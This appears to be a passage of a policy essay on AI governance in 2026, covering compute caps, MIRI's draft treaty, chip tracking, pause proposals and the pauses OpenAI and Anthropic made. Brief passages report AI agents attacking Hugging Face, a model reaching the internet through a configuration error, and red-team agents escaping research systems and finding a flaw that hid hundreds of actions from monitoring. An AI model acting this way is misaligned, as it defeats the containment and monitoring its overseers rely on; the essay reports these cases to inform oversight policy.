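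Comparisons of public models could miss the most important gap. Labenz reports that Kokotajlo expects companies to keep their best systems to themselves as competition intensifies. If so, public models could look evenly matched while one company pulled far ahead in private. Evidence of such a private lead would strengthen the case for requiring companies to disclose what their internal systems can do. Perault opposes many such requirements, partly because he thinks they violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech.

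There is less direct evidence about limits because no government has yet enforced a global cap on training. Critics can check whether, after smaller rules take effect, start-ups stop entering the market, large companies lobby to extend the rules to small rivals, or officials use their powers for other purposes. On present evidence, lawmakers seem able to reduce capture by companies through exemptions and equal access. An enforcer that nobody could remove, or a company or government that no longer needed anyone's cooperation, would be much harder to fix.

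### The checks in force in 2026

According to Labenz, American state bills on advanced AI generally require a company above some threshold to write a safety plan, share it with a regulator or the public, and follow it. Some require an outside audit, while others let the company report on itself. New York's version, the RAISE Act, does not take effect until 1 January 2027, although WXXI News, in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026), reported that developers have to register from November 2026.

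An outside audit is clearly better than a company assessing itself. But an auditor who checks whether the company followed its plan may have no power to say that the plan was bad, and one whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. The makers of a secret loyalty would have hidden it on purpose, so finding it would probably require much longer access than the six days METR had at OpenAI.

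The other main check is a voluntary accord, with no legal force, that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit, in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

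The accord is voluntary, so it puts little burden on start-ups and does little to confirm Perault's fears. It also provides little protection against a company that decides to ignore it. The auditors could still be useful if they published their findings, since staff, customers and legislators could act on them. But a board committee is only as strong as the board, and an overseer whom the president chooses is poorly placed to stop a president from misusing AI. Congress or the courts would need their own access to the systems the government uses, and the legal power to make the government stop using them, to prevent that misuse.

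## How a limit on compute would work

The state bills and the White House accord mostly ask companies to plan, report and accept audits. A limit on compute would forbid some training outright, however good the company's safety plan was. To enforce it, officials would need a quantity they can measure, a way to find the relevant machines and a way to check what those machines are doing.

### Why compute, and how to count it

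Developers need chips, data and good methods to build advanced AI. Data and methods are information, so people can easily copy them and carry them across a border unnoticed. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and seal, and very few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore track almost every new chip from the time it is made.

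Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a system's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. Compute is a rough substitute that developers can estimate in advance.

The usual estimate starts from the number of parameters, the adjustable settings in a system, and the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words it trains on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce an output and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. So

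training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a system with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Many newer systems use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the figure of 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues use. Counting every parameter would make the answer 18 times too high, so an inspector has to know how many parameters a system uses per token as well as how many it has. The formula also fits reinforcement learning poorly, because the system learns from its own attempts at tasks, and producing those attempts takes extra compute.

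The calculation also depends on the speed of the chips. Nvidia's H100, which most proposals use as a yardstick, can perform 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a realistic speed is about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, a thousand H100s would take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their top speed, in which case a thousand H100s would reach the limit in only 11.7 days. The H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Developers could get under a limit by using less precise numbers unless its rules specify how to count those operations. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose prevents this by counting an 8-bit operation as a full one.

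### Thresholds that trigger duties

Some laws already set thresholds in FLOP, but they use them to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and, after amendment, the same revenue test. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

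At the realistic speed above, a developer would need about 10,000 H100s for a month to reach the European threshold and 100,000 to reach the American ones. The 70-billion-parameter system falls below all of these thresholds but would be illegal under Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10^24.

A ceiling set at the wrong level can do more harm than a threshold for duties set at the wrong level. If the threshold is too low, some harmless developers do unnecessary paperwork. If the ceiling is too low, people lose useful systems altogether, and if it is too high, somebody may build the dangerous system it was supposed to prevent. A ceiling therefore needs much better evidence than a threshold, and probably some exceptions.

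### The agreement that MIRI proposes

Scher and colleagues published their fifteen-article draft in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* condensed it for a wider audience in May 2026. Under Article I, each member country promises not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone on its territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove what a developer intended.

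Article III sets up the coalition. The United States and China must both agree before its Executive Council can act. A Coalition Technical Body handles daily work such as tracking chips and testing models. Its director-general can change the thresholds at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Other countries may join the coalition and suggest amendments, but they get a vote only if they also join the Council.

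The training limits are in Article IV:

- Nobody may train a new system with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing system.
- A developer who plans a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute.
- Anyone may carry out a run below 10^22 FLOP without telling the coalition.

By the formula above, the ceiling would still allow a system with 10 billion parameters to train on about 17 trillion tokens. The Technical Body could also permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving vehicles.

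The draft is inconsistent about whether the middle band requires approval. The article requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be present at the site, and allows only training methods on an approved list, but the commentary on the article describes the rule as reporting without approval. The difference matters to a university laboratory, which could work under a reporting rule but might wait months for approval from two rival governments. MIRI's later summary keeps the approval requirement.

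### Finding the chips

Article V requires countries to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared, monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners would keep their chips, and those with small clusters would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each country must give the coalition a register of its clusters that lists their locations and, where possible, serial numbers, and must update it every 90 days. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed.

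The table gives the times Scher and colleagues calculate for clusters of different sizes and the date by which they expect officials to have registered the clusters.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
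| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

For most sizes, officials would find a cluster at about the time it could finish an illegal run. The largest clusters have to be found soonest, and they are also the easiest to find. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips are much harder to find, so officials would have to rely on sales records, informers and offers to buy chips from their owners. The two-year target for the smallest clusters conflicts with Article V, which gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit.

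Smuggled chips are a more serious gap. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If even 1,000 of those stayed hidden and somebody connected them, they could exceed the ceiling in under two weeks. Many of these chips are presumably in ordinary commercial data centres that inspectors would find, but finding the rest would depend on Chinese officials being willing to look for them.

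New chips are easier to control. Under Article VI, inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared building, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could sell chips to one another but normally not to countries outside the agreement. This would give countries a reason to join, since only members could lawfully keep a large stock of AI chips.

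### Checking what the chips do

Members could go on running existing AI systems, so inspectors must be able to distinguish running a system from training one. Article VII lists several methods, including cameras, power measurements and on-site inspectors. One of the more promising is to limit how fast data can move through the cables between chips. With today's training methods, chips that train a large system together have to exchange far more data than chips that only run one. Slow connections would therefore still let the chips run existing systems for customers, but would make it difficult to train a large new one.

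Inspectors can also ask the operator for a log of everything the chips did and rerun part of it to check that the results match. Suppose an operator falsifies 5 percent of the entries to hide a training run. If inspectors rerun 50 random entries, they have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one that is false. This check takes little computing and is fairly powerful, but it works only on chips the inspectors know about. If inspectors can't establish what a set of chips is doing, the operator has to switch them off.

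Better chips could eventually help enforce a limit by reporting their own use or blocking forbidden tasks. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop versions that could resist a government trying to cheat. Until then, they would use on-site inspectors, as nuclear agreements do.

Article X allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites, and a country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. The Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. That rule would make their draft stronger, but the United States and China might then refuse to sign.

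Each government's intelligence service partly makes up for this. The Technical Body must pass everything it learns to both countries, and neither may interfere with the other's satellites. Article X also protects whistleblowers by offering them asylum and cancelling any contract that would silence them. A secret project with 1,000 chips needs engineers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

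### Research and enforcement

Algorithmic progress could still undermine the ceiling, so Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on more efficient AI chips, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and ways to spread one training run across many distant sites. The last restriction protects the chip rules, since a developer who could combine hundreds of small clusters over the internet wouldn't need a big one. Work on a specific application, such as diagnosing disease, stays legal.

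Article IX leaves punishment to each country. Inspectors could interview people who used to do restricted work, track where they work now and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and they suggest paying people to do something else as well as threatening them. They cite a centre founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. The precedent is encouraging, but AI researchers can test some ideas on a desktop computer, without the laboratory and rare materials that weapons scientists need.

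If one country suspects another of cheating, Article XI would give the accused 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII would let any member sabotage or bomb a facility if that member has credible evidence that somebody is using it to develop superintelligence. The attacker would have to take no territory, publish its reasons and state the condition on which it will stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

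The Council reviews whether an attack complied with the rules, but only consensus decisions count, so neither the United States nor China could lose such a review. The rules would probably restrain smaller members more than the two countries best able to carry out an attack.

Scher and colleagues say in both the original and the July 2026 version that the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that the political will doesn't exist. MIRI expects countries to approach it in stages, first jointly promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on things like power grids, then warning each other of large training runs, and only later negotiating limits.

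The claim about technical sufficiency has probably weakened since November 2025. Scher and colleagues proposed leaving existing systems running partly because, as of August 2025, those systems didn't clearly seem able to speed up AI research much. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude was leading a quarter of the company's research and development by August 2026. An agreement signed now would leave that version of Claude in use. Restricted research would still be illegal if an AI did it, but to enforce this, inspectors would have to look at what people ask their systems to do, which is harder and more intrusive than checking for training. Scher and colleagues accept that once systems can automate much of AI development, governments would also have to control how those systems are used.

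### Other ways to limit compute

An earlier proposal, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is simpler but in some ways stricter. It also sets the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, and it would require safeguards such as outside audits above 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 could reach in a month.

Miotti would ban countries from building, owning or using systems above the ceiling. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues consider it impossible to stop people using those models, so Miotti's ban would be much harder to enforce now than when he wrote it. He also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so the treaty would need a rule for converting between them.

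The treaty relies on governments to report their own chips. An international agency would check these reports, but the treaty only commits countries to negotiate in good faith about creating the agency.

Buterin's pause button would limit compute only in an emergency. Coinlive reports that the cut of 90 to 99 percent would last one to two years, to give people time to prepare. BitDegree's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes Global Limits to Halt Superintelligent AI Danger* gives the same duration and adds that permission for chips to keep running would go through a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter.

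A 90 percent cut in compute would mostly delay frontier training, while a 99 percent cut would stop almost all of it. Suppose a training run takes three months on all of a company's chips. With a tenth of its compute, the company would need two and a half years for the run, so it could finish most of it during a two-year pause. With a hundredth, it would need 25 years.

Unlike a ceiling on training, Buterin's pause would also limit how much people can use existing systems. That would slow AI systems that were doing AI research, but it would also cut off hospitals and businesses that had come to rely on AI, unless somebody decided which uses should get the remaining compute. The controls have to be in the chips before the emergency. If Scher and colleagues are right that secure controls are years away, and owners then need more time to replace their old chips, nobody could use the pause soon.

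Senator Sanders's moratorium on new data centres would be the easiest of these limits to enforce, because it would require no treaty or count of FLOP and inspectors can easily see a building site. It would also be the least precise, since a ban on construction alone wouldn't stop a company from putting faster chips into an old building or building in another country. A large site takes at least several months to build, so the moratorium would have little effect on available compute in its first weeks.

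| Proposal | What it limits | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | New training above 10^24 FLOP, unmonitored clusters and some research | The United States and China together | No end date, with a review every three years |
| Miotti's treaty | Building, owning or using systems above 10^24 FLOP, and any human-level AI | Member countries, and later an international agency | Until the agency has compelling evidence that it can build such systems safely |
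| Buterin's pause | 90 to 99 percent of available compute, for training and use | Several international bodies | One to two years |
| Sanders's moratorium | New AI data centres in the United States | Congress | As long as the law stands |

A construction ban or a register of chips would make a later ceiling on compute easier to enforce, and an emergency switch would make the ceiling safer.

### How a limit would end

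People who support a temporary limit have to say what would end it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none of them states a goal that would end the treaty once met. They mostly set how long the treaty lasts or how a country can leave.

Finke judges possible conditions for lifting a limit mainly by how accurately they would show that the danger had fallen. He also considers how much freedom they leave to governments, how easily everyone could verify them and whether earlier treaties used something similar. No condition does well on all four. A fixed date is easy to verify and many earlier treaties have used one, but it can arrive when AI is no safer, and companies can prepare to race as soon as the limit ends.

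A period without AI accidents is a poor test for when to lift a limit on compute. The systems people use under the limit are less powerful than the ones they would build afterwards, so a good safety record is weak evidence that the later systems would be safe. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an accident on purpose.

Finke considers progress in safety the most accurate condition for lifting the limit, but people would have to agree on how to measure it. He describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful material. They often succeeded, but no one succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had used the first result as its condition, governments would have lifted the limit too soon.

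A council of experts could weigh several kinds of evidence instead, as Scher and colleagues suggest when they ask for agreement among alignment researchers. But governments might not accept its verdict. One worried mainly about unemployment could think the experts were answering the wrong question, and another might be willing to take more risk.

Finke therefore suggests that countries adopt the limit first and work out the conditions for raising it later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering loss of control, misuse and severe damage to society. If countries accepted these conditions, they could raise the limit in steps as they met them. Raising the limit in steps is safer than removing it all at once, because researchers could study somewhat more capable systems before anyone built much more capable ones.

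He would also let a country leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. He has in mind an outside country that buys enough chips to catch up and starts to build. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so members would have just enough time to respond. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. He points to the United States, which left a treaty on missile defence in 2002, and to North Korea, whose departure from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty many countries still don't recognise.

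Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. A country would have to give a year's notice and, before it left, disable or give up its large clusters and its equipment for making AI chips. This would remove most of the advantage of leaving, but the government would have to do it just when it had decided that its supreme interests were in danger. A government that expected to want to leave someday would be reluctant to sign.

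The two plans also differ in what happens if governments never agree that AI is safe. Finke's limit expires after five years unless governments agree to extend it for two more, so a country that wants to race can reject every proposed condition and wait. Scher and colleagues' limit continues until the United States and China both agree to relax it, so either country can keep it in place indefinitely.

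## Whether a limit would hold, and how it could backfire

### Better algorithms

Finke's limit would run for five years, and Scher and colleagues' limit has no end date. Algorithmic progress would steadily weaken a ceiling that stayed at 10^24 FLOP all that time. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a regulator who wants to hold capability constant has to lower the ceiling after t years to

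10^24 / r^t

Estimates of r differ widely. Scher and colleagues cite one of about three, while the later analysis by their team put the rate as high as 60 for matching an existing system. The last column of the table covers runs of 10^22 FLOP, which their draft would let anyone carry out without telling the coalition.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Ceiling needed after five years | When a 10^22 run matches today's 10^24 run |
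|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^21 FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP | 1.1 years |

An owner could keep at most 16 H100s outside a monitored building. At the threefold rate, that cluster would reach the five-year ceiling in about three days. At the sixfold rate, a single chip would reach it in a day and a half. At the 60-fold rate, one chip would need little more than a second, and nobody could enforce the ceiling.

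The 60-fold rate probably wouldn't last under a limit, though nobody has measured how fast algorithms improve under one. A developer trying to match an existing system can copy known methods and learn from that system's output. If nobody trained stronger systems, there would be less to copy. Researchers also test new methods by training systems, so a limit on training would slow some of their work.

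A fixed ceiling can still delay a dangerous system. If such a system would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, a ceiling of 10^24 would keep it out of reach for about eight years at the threefold rate, five at the sixfold rate and a little over two at the 60-fold rate. Eight years is close to the nine-year wait in Bostrom's worked case, but two is far too short.

Restricting research could keep the limit effective for longer. If restrictions cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the ceiling would have to fall only to 1.3 × 10^23 after five years, and an unreported run wouldn't match today's ceiling for 11 years. The restrictions could therefore help a great deal even if they didn't stop every researcher. Their main weakness is that they would hide the rate of progress from the people who set the ceiling. Outsiders now learn about better methods largely from papers and released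 models. If the remaining research went on in secret, the coalition could leave the ceiling too high without knowing it.

A lower ceiling also does more harm to ordinary uses. A ceiling of 4 × 10^21 would forbid training a system with one billion parameters on a trillion tokens, and a system that size can run on a phone.

OpenAI has proposed a kind of limit that would avoid this problem. In an essay published on 30 November 2026 and summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say they want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before their systems pass successive capability thresholds. They consider "perplexity", a measure of how well a system predicts text, the most promising basis for those thresholds. If a system typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and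 better systems score lower. A better algorithm improves the score just as more compute does, so the threshold could stay the same as algorithms improve.

But reinforcement learning can make a system much better at a task without making it better at predicting text, and the perplexity score depends on which text the testers choose. OpenAI would use other evaluations too. Regulators would also need access to the system itself to measure its perplexity, whereas they can count chips from the factory onwards.

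### Chips that pile up during a pause

Critics of a pause also worry about a compute overhang, a stock of chips much larger than developers needed to train their best systems so far. If the world's stock doubled every year during a four-year ban on large training runs, developers could use 16 times as many chips on the day the ban ended. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the first new run could be equivalent to one about 1,300 times as large as the last run before the ban.

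Without the ban, developers might have reached the same point by the same date or sooner. The overhang is dangerous because, after a ban, they would get there in one jump and could not study the systems in between. That matters a lot to anyone who hopes to learn about dangerous systems from slightly weaker ones.

The jump happens only if factories keep making chips, customers keep buying them and the limit ends all at once. A ban on training would remove one of the main reasons to buy AI chips, though companies would still want some to run existing systems. Sanders's moratorium would prevent much of the build-up in the United States, since owners would soon run out of places to put new chips. Scher and colleagues' draft would track new chips but let monitored factories keep making them, so the stock could grow. Buterin's pause would create an overhang almost immediately, because all the chips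 it switched off would be available again when it ended.

Governments could avoid most of the jump by raising the limit in steps, as Finke suggests. If they doubled the maximum permitted size of a run every six months, a 16-fold increase would take two years. They would have to enforce those steps just when companies were most eager to race, but inspectors would already know where the chips were.

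The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, counts the lack of an overhang among the lucky features of the present situation. Developers use new chips almost as soon as they can get them, so hardware limits the speed of progress and people have some chance to correct mistakes. A supporter of a pause replied in a published rebuttal that the overhang hardly matters, because progress would speed up far more once AI research no longer needed people. That may be true, but the two effects would add together, since stored-up chips could also run more AIs doing research.

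### Rivals who don't stop

If the United States paused alone, Leicht expects that chips, money and talent would move elsewhere and the same work would resume outside the reach of democratic law. Under a treaty, a single country that refused to join could become the place where developers go to build AGI.

China is the rival people worry about most. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A five-year American halt would last much longer than that lead.

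But catching up is easier than overtaking, because a follower can copy the leader only until it matches the leader's last system, and then it has to make its own discoveries. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does and doubts that China would go on to push the frontier much further. American controls on chip exports make it harder for China to do so, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the US government has licensed some sales, including Nvidia's H200 processors. A unilateral delay of six months therefore looks acceptable, but it would be reckless to rely on China to make no progress for five years.

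Competition with China is a decisive objection to a pause only for someone who would accept a pause that included China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first is about rivals. Zvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely, but Zvi sees no explanation of how the company would find that out in time.

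The rebuttal to Leicht rejects the question of who wins, because its author thinks the race will probably end in extinction whoever is ahead. That reasoning holds if catastrophe is nearly certain, but someone who puts the risk at 10 percent still has to care who controls AI in the other 90 percent of cases.

In late September 2026, after a state visit by Xi Jinping, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The two governments planned another exchange for November.

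Trump and Xi met again in China that month. According to VOA, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

Neither agreement limits anyone's AI training. The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if one country's AI agents attacked computers in the other without orders, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The military promise would be hard to verify, because outsiders can't see how an officer uses a machine's recommendation.

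To verify a limit on training, each country would have to let the other's inspectors see its chips and check their work. The inspectors wouldn't need to find every chip at first. If a dangerous system took 10^27 FLOP, 10,000 hidden H100s would need about three years to train it. But if the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, then after two years the same chips could train it in about four months. Secrecy that both countries could tolerate at the start of a treaty might therefore become dangerous, so inspections would have to become stricter over time.

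### Whether campaigning for a pause makes things worse

Leicht argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. He wrote this just after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill to stop data centre construction.

Leicht's first reason is that AI is developing in unusually favourable conditions. There is no overhang, several private companies share the lead and so have to compete for customers and staff, and liberal democracies control most of the supply chain. A pause could disrupt these conditions, and worse ones might replace them. The rebuttal responds that a pause is meant to improve the situation, so it makes no sense to treat the result as a matter of chance. It adds that competition between companies drives the race, and that Leicht's list omits the biggest problem, unsolved alignment.

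He accepted that he hadn't fully developed this part of his case, then gave a better version. He argued that the AI industry depends on enormous investment and might not survive a pause, but everyone would still know that advanced AI was possible. Governments and others might then pursue it by methods that need fewer visible data centres. This is a serious risk of a badly enforced pause, but a weaker objection to a treaty that restricts research as well as chips.

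Leicht also doubts that a pause could pass, because its supporters come from the left and right edges of American politics and most federal laws need 60 votes in the Senate. Moderate Democrats rejected the moratorium within hours, calling it "idiocy" and "China First". According to the rebuttal, AI is becoming important to voters faster than any other issue, so today's votes are a poor guide to next year's, and passing a law is no success if it doesn't solve the problem.

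His most important argument is that campaigners might get the wrong pause:

1. A pause works only if an enforceable treaty covers every country that could build advanced AI.
2. A domestic moratorium is much quicker and easier to pass than a treaty.
3. Most of the coalition behind a moratorium cares more about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies than about extinction.
4. So politicians will pass the domestic version, claim a victory before an election and put off the treaty.
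5. That version would move AI development abroad and leave the world less safe.

The rebuttal disputes step 4, predicting that the national security establishment would resist a unilateral pause and that the president would veto it or seek an international agreement instead. It also disputes step 5, on the grounds that some people worried about extinction would welcome any slowdown. The bill includes export controls, which should make it harder to move development abroad.

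Leicht thinks those controls can't stop supply chains from shifting over time. He also replied that the veto scenario requires officials strong enough to delay a popular law, yet unable or unwilling to block it. Public pressure that persuaded 60 senators would probably move the president too. His argument is stronger, because a plan shouldn't depend on its opponents fixing it. But he doesn't show that a moratorium would do more harm than good. If existing American chips kept running and export controls held for a few years, a moratorium might slow everyone a little.

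How much his argument should worry a campaigner depends on how much a treaty would help compared with how much a lone moratorium would hurt. Suppose a treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points and a lone moratorium would raise it by one. The campaign would then do good on balance if it were more than a fifth as likely to lead to the treaty as to the moratorium. If the two effects were the same size, the treaty would have to be the more likely result.

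Campaigners often say that a radical demand makes moderate measures look reasonable. Leicht answers that this works only if moderates want a milder version of the same thing, and that no such moderates existed. According to the rebuttal, arguments for a pause will build support for other measures against the same risks, such as controls built into chips. Leicht's claim has since been weakened, because by late November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking for limits on the pace or capability of AI. The break-in at Hugging Face may have done more to cause this than any campaign.

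Leicht would start with transparency and protection for whistleblowers, then build independent auditing, and finally pass narrow rules to fix the problems the auditors find. The strongest point against him is the rebuttal's question about what happens if the auditors find that a system is too dangerous to build. Audits and a pause aren't alternatives if an audit might show that a pause is necessary, so he needs to specify who could order one. Supporters of an immediate pause could reasonably use his first two steps too, because a treaty would need much of the same information.

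### What the companies stopped in 2026

In July 2026 an open letter by employees of AI companies, "Pacing the Frontier", called for a slower pace. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that by 19 August all the leading companies had backed the letter and adopted the word "pacing", but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Both were releasing some models later or to selected partners first, and OpenAI was also pausing some of its work.

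OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident, early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and rapid progress in its own research. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a system learns from a huge body of data.

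| Pause | What stopped | How long | What the company required before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models it meant to release | Two weeks | More secure research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date given on 18 August | Evidence from smaller runs that the model was aligned and the safeguards worked |
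| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Attempts by its own agents to break out, and repairs to the flaws they found |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment, in the company's own judgement |

OpenAI's August pause is modest evidence that a voluntary promise made in advance can matter, though a company can also withdraw such a promise before having to act on it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety policy had committed it to pausing development at the critical level, and that it had never before paused part of its work over safety. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic dropped a comparable commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it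 to control. It did so in February, before the most serious incidents of the year.

The September pause shows that even a short stop can be useful. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them move between machines and reach the live internet. The company fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that an earlier review by METR and Redwood Research had found another flaw, which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

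These repairs partly answer Amodei's (2026) question in *We Must Pace the Frontier* about what anyone would do with the extra time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying the available models to learn about dangerous ones was like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers can learn much more from them. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI used its 11 days to strengthen security measures, which help to contain a misaligned system but don't make it aligned.

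Anthropic's delay was longer. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, that more than 100 other employees were following, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time.

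Outsiders have no good way to check the delay, as Tech Trenches complains in *Same Song, New Ticker*. Nobody outside the company saw the original date, and nobody outside will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock market listing in October. That makes the delay more believable, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. It also means the announcement on 30 November was less of a new sacrifice than it sounded. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent that morning, but index funds had to buy them the same day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

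### Why short pauses are a poor test of a binding limit

All of these pauses were too short to test the main ways a limit could fail. At the threefold rate, algorithms improve by only about 3 percent in 11 days and 13 percent in six weeks, and stocks of chips hardly change. A company with a lead of a few months can stop for two weeks and still be ahead, so stopping is weak evidence that it would accept a limit lasting years.

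Each company also chose what to pause and decided when it had done enough, so none had to obey a rule it disliked. A binding limit would apply even to the company least willing to stop, and we can learn least about that company from these examples. The pauses do count against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a leading company to slow down. OpenAI went ahead with its September pause despite what it said was a real competitive disadvantage.

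Companies have had trouble going further together. In September Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) warned in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the companies might struggle to agree. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. His plan started with outside evaluators inside each company, then moved to common limits among companies in democracies, and then to agreements with authoritarian governments. He stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

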